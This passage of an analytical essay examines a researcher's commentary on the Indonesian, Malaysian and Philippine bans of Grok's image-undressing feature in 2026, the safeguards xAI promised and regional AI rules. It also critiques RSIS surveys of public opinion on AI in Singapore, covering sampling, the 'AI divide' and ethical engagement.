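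The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January and imposed it the next day. It treated Grok's undressing feature as a cybercrime, in the category of online sexual abuse of children.

The Lowy Institute published Trajano's analysis, *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, on 19 January. She argued that Southeast Asian countries, usually late to regulate AI, had become early movers. Eight days later, RSIS published an adapted version, *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), which introduced a mistake. It opens with a row over Britain's "banning of Grok", but Britain had only threatened a ban, as Trajano explains later in the piece. The new version was also out of date, because she still wrote as if all three blocks were in place, although the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access by 27 January.

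### Religion or regulatory habit?

Trajano thinks Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok because they had political incentives, cared about their reputations abroad and had experience of blocking websites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. They already had the laws and the technical routine. Indonesia and Malaysia are mostly Muslim and the Philippines is mostly Catholic, but she rejects religious conservatism as a "knee-jerk" explanation. Other conservative or religious societies faced the same images, she says, and did not act as aggressively.

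Her evidence is thin. She names none of the other conservative societies and does not ask whether they had similar powers to block a platform. A country without those powers would have done nothing however devout it was, so its inaction is weak evidence about the role of religion. India is a harder case for her own explanation. It showed that it could block a platform when it banned TikTok in 2020, yet it gave X a 72-hour ultimatum over Grok and had not restricted access when Mohamed Shareef surveyed the response in *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*. Trajano's appeal to political incentives might explain the difference, but she does not say what the incentives were.

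The two explanations overlap. Shareef, a former technology official in the Maldives, points out that both Muslim-majority countries had anti-pornography laws, which gave them extra legal grounds to act fast. Angelica Ang (2026) reports in Fortune's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* that Indonesia has used its 2008 Pornography Act to charge people who post on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Some of the experience that Trajano credits therefore comes from enforcing public morality, and religion may have shaped those laws.

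Trajano goes further and says that the three governments based their action on digital safety and rights, "not on moral regulation". This fits Indonesia's statement well but Malaysia's less well. DW quotes the Malaysian regulator objecting to images that were "obscene, sexually explicit, indecent, grossly offensive, and non-consensual", and only the last of these terms is about the rights of the person in the picture.

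She is more convincing on the Philippines, which framed the problem as child abuse, and in her narrower claim that the governments were not driven "solely" by religious or cultural feeling. Sexual images of children are a good reason to act in any culture. Existing blocking powers probably explain much of why these three governments acted within days.

A rule that lets a ministry block any platform for "prohibited content" can also be used against critics or inconvenient services, a risk Trajano leaves out. Indonesia used its 2020 regulation to block PayPal and the games store Steam in 2022 because they had not registered. Trajano treats this kind of experience as an asset, and in the Grok case it was one, but she does not discuss courts, appeals or limits on how long a block may last.

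### What the companies promised

Her main lesson is that governments can act against a specific harm without waiting for a general AI law. The blocks support this, at least on speed. Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice, and all three countries had commitments from the companies by 1 February.

The Philippines lifted its ban first, on 21 January. *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (Lema, 2026) quotes the country's cybercrime centre as saying that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation". *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) describes more limited changes, with tighter restrictions on prompts about real people and stricter moderation. A chatbot that cannot edit photographs is much easier to police than one that edits them but refuses certain requests. Philippine officials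 said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after meeting X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X confirmed it had put the required measures in place, and that the regulator accepted this subject to continued monitoring. The regulator had earlier appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, according to TRT World's *Malaysia restores access to Musk's Grok after deepfake safeguards added* (2026).

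Indonesia kept its ban on Grok the longest. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that X sent the minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal enforcement and procedures for handling incidents. The ministry called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said it could block Grok again.

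Trajano wants governments to expect more than this from companies that offer high-risk AI systems. In her Grok commentary she lists four duties:

- assess the risks of the system;
- build safety into image tools from the start;
- take down harmful content quickly;
- talk to regulators before entering the market.

The January promises come closest to the second. They covered repairs to a product already on sale and did not oblige xAI to consult anyone before releasing its next image tool. A block gives a government leverage over a company for as long as the company wants to return to the market. A government would need a standing rule to make all AI companies meet the four duties in advance, so Trajano's praise for quick enforcement leads back to her general case for binding regulation.

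People could easily get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which defeats most national blocks by sending a user's traffic through another country. Trajano warns that users may evade bans or move to less regulated services, but gives no figures for how many did. In March 2025 she made the same point about Midjourney and concluded that bans were a cop-out. She never reconciles this view with her approval of the Grok blocks. The best defence of the blocks is that they were meant to put pressure on X, and did so until it changed its product. That only required X to lose some users and suffer some embarrassment. The blocks did nothing about other apps that make the same kind of picture.

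### Common rules in ASEAN and the EU

Trajano also worries that separate national bans will fragment the market. Companies would face different rules in each country, and people would be least safe where the rules are weakest. The end of the Philippine ban gives this some support. xAI agreed to change the chatbot for the local market, according to The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026), but that promise doesn't protect users in other countries, such as Laos.

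Shareef observes that Indonesia, with 275 million people, and Malaysia, with 34 million, are big enough that losing them would matter to a platform, and he advises small states to act as a group. If Brunei or Timor-Leste acted alone to block Grok, it would have little effect. This is a stronger argument for ASEAN action than Trajano's point about inconsistent rules, since it shows what the smaller members would gain. She suggests starting with sexual deepfakes and child protection, on which ASEAN already has a declaration. That is sensible, because governments that disagree about AI in general can still agree on these issues.

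The European Union has since adopted a common rule, a ban on "nudification" apps that also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Indonesia had blocked Grok almost 11 months earlier, so the Southeast Asian governments acted far more quickly. But the EU's ban is permanent, applies in all 27 member states and is not aimed at a single company.

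The EU's experience since January also supports Trajano's point about targeted rules. The EU added the ban through an amendment to its AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) explains that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU already had a comprehensive law, but it still dealt with the specific harm before the general duties.

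The Philippines had a chance to raise the matter as ASEAN's chair in 2026. *ASEAN may look to Grok episode to align AI oversight* (Galvez, 2026) reported in January that Philippine technology secretary Henry Aguda thought the case could be a reference point for aligning the members' AI policies. ASEAN's AI Safety Network predates the Grok scandal, and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary.

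There is little sign that the chairmanship produced the common standards Trajano wanted. At the May summit, the leaders' AI plans centred on helping small businesses. GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026) reports that the leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for an AI hub for such firms. They came closest to addressing the Grok problem when they promised new regional plans on violence against women and children, "including in the digital domain". They also expected to sign a digital economy agreement in November that, according to the Inquirer, covers online safety and AI cooperation as well as e-commerce, payments and data flows.

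The Philippines handed the ASEAN chair for 2027 to Singapore on 17 November, at the end of its last summit as chair. Trajano had wanted Singapore to be the first to adopt binding AI rules, though it was not one of the three countries that blocked Grok. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants further steps towards a single ASEAN market. If he means to include digital services, members would have a commercial reason to agree on what an image generator may do.

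## Her surveys of what people in Singapore think of AI

In 2023, Trajano advised ASEAN to study public opinion on AI in each country. She and her colleagues surveyed people in Singapore in May 2024, and RSIS has since published three reports on public attitudes there. In *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*, Trajano, Seet and colleagues (2025) looked at what people know about AI, how they use it and what they expect of it. A second report, published in November 2025, covers whom they trust to oversee it. In *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, Cayabyab and Trajano (2026) asked whether people who take ethics seriously also support AI and its regulation.

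The September 2025 and May 2026 reports use the same survey, and the November report very probably does too. RSIS lists the same four authors for the September and November reports. The November report also covers support for AI research, use and regulation, which are the three attitudes that Cayabyab and Trajano take from the 2024 data.

A polling company sent the online questionnaire to its panels, whose members earn points towards shopping vouchers. The researchers kept 1,014 of 1,200 responses, all from people aged 21 and over, and weighted them by ethnicity to make up for the ones they discarded. They call the result nationally representative, which slightly overstates it, because weighting by ethnicity does not correct for age or for how comfortable people are online. Only 12.8 per cent of the sample were 59 or older, which looks low for an ageing country, and nobody was over 77. Older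 people who answer online surveys for vouchers are also likely to know more about technology than others their age, so the survey may understate the gap between old and young.

### Opinion as a security matter

Trajano and her co-authors say opinion surveys matter to security because of cognitive warfare, which uses public opinion as a weapon to influence how a population behaves. They argue that experts dominate the debate on new technologies, and that policymakers who don't know what the public thinks may not see where it is vulnerable. A hostile campaign could, for instance, play on a fear that many people already hold.

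The argument is reasonable, but the survey covers only part of it. The report has no results on how people react to a fake or to a foreign campaign. It describes opinions that an adversary might exploit but doesn't show how easy that would be.

### What people said in May 2024

Of the respondents, 44.8 per cent said they were somewhat or very familiar with AI, and 28.8 per cent said they had never used it. The most common use was in education and research (40.6 per cent), ahead of general work (19.7 per cent) and personal use (16 per cent). ChatGPT was by far the most popular tool, with 601 users. The report gives this as 71.3 per cent, but 601 is only 59 per cent of the sample, so the 71.3 per cent must be a share of a different total.

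Opinion leaned towards optimism, with 64.9 per cent agreeing that people would use AI for good and 50.8 per cent agreeing that people would use it to cause harm. Trajano and colleagues call the worried group "almost equal" in number, but a gap of 14 points is too large for that description. Because the two figures add up to more than 100, at least 15.7 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and the true share is almost certainly higher. On whether they could trust AI ethically, 38.1 per cent were neutral and 37.5 per cent somewhat agreed.

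The researchers also asked people to list harms in their own words. Scams and other cyber threats made up 46.3 per cent of the answers, and social effects such as job loss, overreliance and misinformation made up 33.3 per cent. Military use, the subject of Trajano's 2023 warning about an arms race, accounted for 6.8 per cent. The face-swap fraud she mentioned in the same commentary is much closer to what people in Singapore fear. CMOtech Asia's *Singaporeans embrace AI but trust remains low, report finds* (2025) reports that 74 per cent were still concerned about online scams in a later survey by the research firm Forrester.

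### The AI divide

Trajano calls the gap between social groups in knowledge and use of AI the "AI divide". Education had the strongest link with familiarity with AI, and younger people, men and people with higher incomes also reported knowing more about it. AI use rose with education and income and fell with age. She and her co-authors worry that people who know less about AI and use it less will lose out on jobs and information.

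Later evidence supports them on education. Teo (2026), in *To win the AI adoption race*, warned of gaps by social class and gender. According to the Institute of Policy Studies' summary of her article (*IPS Update*, 2026), 84 per cent of degree holders in Singapore use AI chatbots, compared with 31 per cent of people with secondary education or less. Question wording is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

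### People who say they have never used AI

Trajano and colleagues offer two explanations for the 28.8 per cent who reported no use of AI. These people may never have encountered it, or they may encounter it every day in social media feeds and online shops without recognising it. The researchers find the second possibility more troubling, because people who don't notice AI may be easier to manipulate. In their recommendations, they rely heavily on this second explanation, writing that these respondents reported no use "despite likely engaging with it indirectly".

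They are probably right that almost everyone in Singapore encounters AI, but they did not measure whether people notice it. Someone may know that an algorithm chooses their videos and still say they have never *used* AI, because they think that means typing questions into a chatbot. Others avoid AI on purpose. AsiaOne's *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026) describes a 27-year-old executive assistant who could automate much of her routine work but prefers not to, because checking and fixing the output often takes too long. A better survey would list everyday services, such as translation apps, spam filters and map directions, and ask people which ones they use and which they think contain AI.

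The researchers also take ChatGPT's popularity as a sign that people lack technical confidence and don't understand where AI is used. This doesn't follow, because ChatGPT was the best-known AI product of the time and an expert could easily have given the same answer.

Noticing AI may not protect people much from its influence. The NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences' *Understanding user interactions and perceptions of AI risk in Singapore* (2023) summarises a study that both the September and May reports cite. The study used five focus groups with 36 people. The participants knew that companies tailor algorithms for marketing and tried to outsmart the algorithms, but the algorithms still influenced many of them. A sample this small can't represent the whole country.

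### Does fear come from ignorance?

Trajano and her co-authors found that education was the factor most closely tied to how much potential for harm people saw in AI, and that people with advanced degrees saw more. This suggests the opposite of what they write in their introduction, that public fear of AI "likely stems from the lack of knowledge" and from uncertainty.

Part of the claim is still defensible. Agreeing that people will use AI to cause harm is a prediction that a well-informed person can make calmly. People who knew AI better and used it more also trusted it more on ethics, which the researchers take as a hint that exposure reduces scepticism. It could just as easily be that people who already trust AI choose to use it, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. The report also gives no separate measure of fear, so it can't show that the least informed people were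 the most afraid.

The difference matters for policy. If people are afraid because they don't understand AI, a course will help. If they are afraid because they know that criminals use it to steal money, a course may teach them to spot some scams, but they will still have good reason to worry until there are fewer scams.

### Trust at home and abroad

According to RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), people in Singapore trust their own government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI, but have little confidence in the United States, China or international organisations. Trajano and her co-authors conclude that trusted national institutions should shape and apply the rules for AI.

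Other surveys also find high trust in the government. An article by ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, cites a 2026 survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which 81 per cent of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI, against a global average of 54 per cent. People are less sure about the government as a source of information, with 41 per cent in the Forrester survey naming it the most credible voice on AI risk.

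This result is awkward for Trajano's earlier work, because in 2023 she hoped for a UN agency to bring the world's AI rules closer together, and international bodies are among the institutions the Singapore public trusts least. Relying on home institutions is also difficult in practice. ChatGPT, which dominated the 2024 survey, is an American product, so people were using AI from a country they did not trust to oversee it. Singapore can set conditions for selling such a tool but has little say in how an American company trains the model behind it. The armed forces are also an odd choice of overseer, since a military that uses AI has its own interest in how strict the rules are.

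Opinion of the United States has since worsened. In a regional survey covered by the MIT Center for International Studies' *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington*, the share of Singapore respondents who distrusted the country rose from 47.2 per cent in 2025 to 62.6 per cent in 2026. The share who picked China as the power ASEAN should side with, if it had to choose, rose from 47.1 to 66.3 per cent. The article interprets this as hedging, not a turn towards Beijing. The survey questions were about the two powers in general, not AI, but the results suggest that a report on "US-China dynamics" needs newer data than May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

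### Ethical people and regulation

In the third and most original report, Cayabyab and Trajano start from the common view that ethics slows innovation and ask whether people who care about ethics oppose AI. They measure what they call ethical engagement, or how much people say they weigh right and wrong in everyday decisions. They use the Santa Clara Ethics Scale, a questionnaire that Thomas Plante and Anna McCreadie published in 2019. It covers general moral habits, such as considering how one's actions affect others, and isn't specific to AI.

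People who scored high on the scale were more familiar with AI, used it more often, and gave stronger support to AI research, use and regulation. The link with support for regulation was the strongest, followed by research and then use. The links with familiarity and frequency of use were weaker. So the people who most wanted rules for AI were not, on the whole, hostile to it.

Cayabyab and Trajano suggest that a sense of moral responsibility leads people to find out about AI, try it and form a considered view. They end by calling ethical engagement "a critical driver" of public support. That is too strong, because a survey taken at one moment can show a correlation but not that one thing causes the other.

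The link itself may partly result from how the survey measured it. The scale records how ethical people say they are, and most people like to think well of themselves. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, particularly if they are hurrying to collect their points. Such a person would score as highly ethical and as supporting AI research, AI use and regulation, without having thought about any of them.

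The results fit this suspicion. Ethical engagement went with support for everything, and it was linked more closely to opinions, which a habit of agreeing distorts most, than to how often people used AI. But the results also fit Cayabyab and Trajano's own explanation. They could test for this habit by adding statements that point in opposite directions, such as "the government should regulate AI more strictly" and "regulation of AI has gone too far", since someone who agrees with both is probably agreeing out of habit.

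Of the demographic factors, age had the strongest link with support for regulation. Older people used AI less but wanted more oversight. Cayabyab and Trajano think older people worry more about the risks, and cite the focus-group study, which is too small to show how a population differs by age. Older people may also favour rules because they would lose less if a tool became harder to get. People with more education and higher incomes favoured regulation too, and they were among the most familiar with AI. Support for rules therefore came both from people who use AI less and from people who know it well, which should encourage a government considering binding regulation.

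### Two years later

The third report's data were two years old when it came out. *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* (Ngo, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 3,713 residents surveyed in October and November 2025 used AI chatbots, many of them for more private purposes than the study and office work that dominated in 2024. The Star's *One in 10 Singaporeans do not have close friendships* (2026), on the same survey, adds that a minority turned to AI for companionship. *Singapore consumers adopt autonomous AI despite trust fears* (Salivio, 2026) covers a smaller survey of 502 people by the consultancy EY, in which 84 per cent had used AI in the previous six months and 15 per cent had used AI that acts on their behalf. These figures don't show a trend, because each survey asked about something different. But people who answered in May 2024 were judging a narrower set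 of tools, well before the Grok scandal.

Blackbox Research surveyed 1,533 citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and over in July 2026 for its *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026), which has the closest match to Trajano's sample. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent said AI had improved their quality of life and 10 per cent said it had worsened it. Yet 52 per cent were concerned about their careers, and 65 per cent thought it was too early to tell whether AI's overall effect would be good or bad. Respondents still had the mixture of hope and worry that Trajano's team found, but it was now based more on experience.

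The income gap also remains. Among high earners, 79 per cent said AI had improved their lives, compared with 53 per cent of low earners. But 71 per cent of high earners thought the measures to help workers adapt were insufficient, compared with 49 per cent of low earners. Again, the people who gain most from AI are also more critical, which counts against the idea that concern comes from ignorance.

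The 2024 findings on age look the least secure. In AsiaOne's June 2026 survey, adults under 35 reported the lowest use of AI and were more likely to think its impact was negative. Blackbox Research found that 60 per cent of people in their twenties feared for their careers, a higher share than in the population as a whole. One news site's survey is not enough to overturn Trajano's finding that the young use AI more, but it is a reason to check her team's advice to concentrate training on older people against new data. It also suggests that young people now have their own reasons to want regulation.

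### What the reports recommend

In the September report, Trajano and her co-authors put education first. They want schools to teach AI literacy from primary level, in the humanities and vocational courses as well as in computing. They also recommend that SkillsFuture, the national adult training programme, offer more courses for older people, low earners and mid-career workers, and that foreign workers have similar opportunities. Companies and agencies should label AI systems clearly and explain them in plain language. Labelling is the best way to help people who don't notice when they are using AI, because it would help whether they make up 5 per cent of the population or 50.

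Cayabyab and Trajano go further in 2026. Their main proposals are:

- a national standard for teaching AI ethics;
- subsidies for devices, internet access and training, with an "AI equity index" to track the divide;
- a citizens' panel to advise on AI, and public dashboards that show how key public services use it;
- enforceable rules and regular independent audits for high-impact AI in areas such as healthcare, social services and policing.

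The equity index would fix the reports' own weakness, since regular data would show whether the divide is growing. The proposal on ethics teaching is less well supported. Cayabyab and Trajano recommend it partly because ethical engagement is associated with support for AI governance, and they hope it will produce "constructive civic buy-in". If the link is only a correlation, more teaching may not bring more support. A good ethics course should also leave students free to conclude that some uses of AI are wrong, which a government funding the course to win support might not welcome.

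The call for enforceable rules is closest to Trajano's advice to ASEAN. She and Cayabyab would first apply such rules to the state's own systems, where a mistake can deprive someone of medical treatment or welfare payments. This is a more modest first step than the general AI law she wanted Singapore to pass ahead of its neighbours. It is also easier, because a government can regulate its own agencies without scaring off investors.
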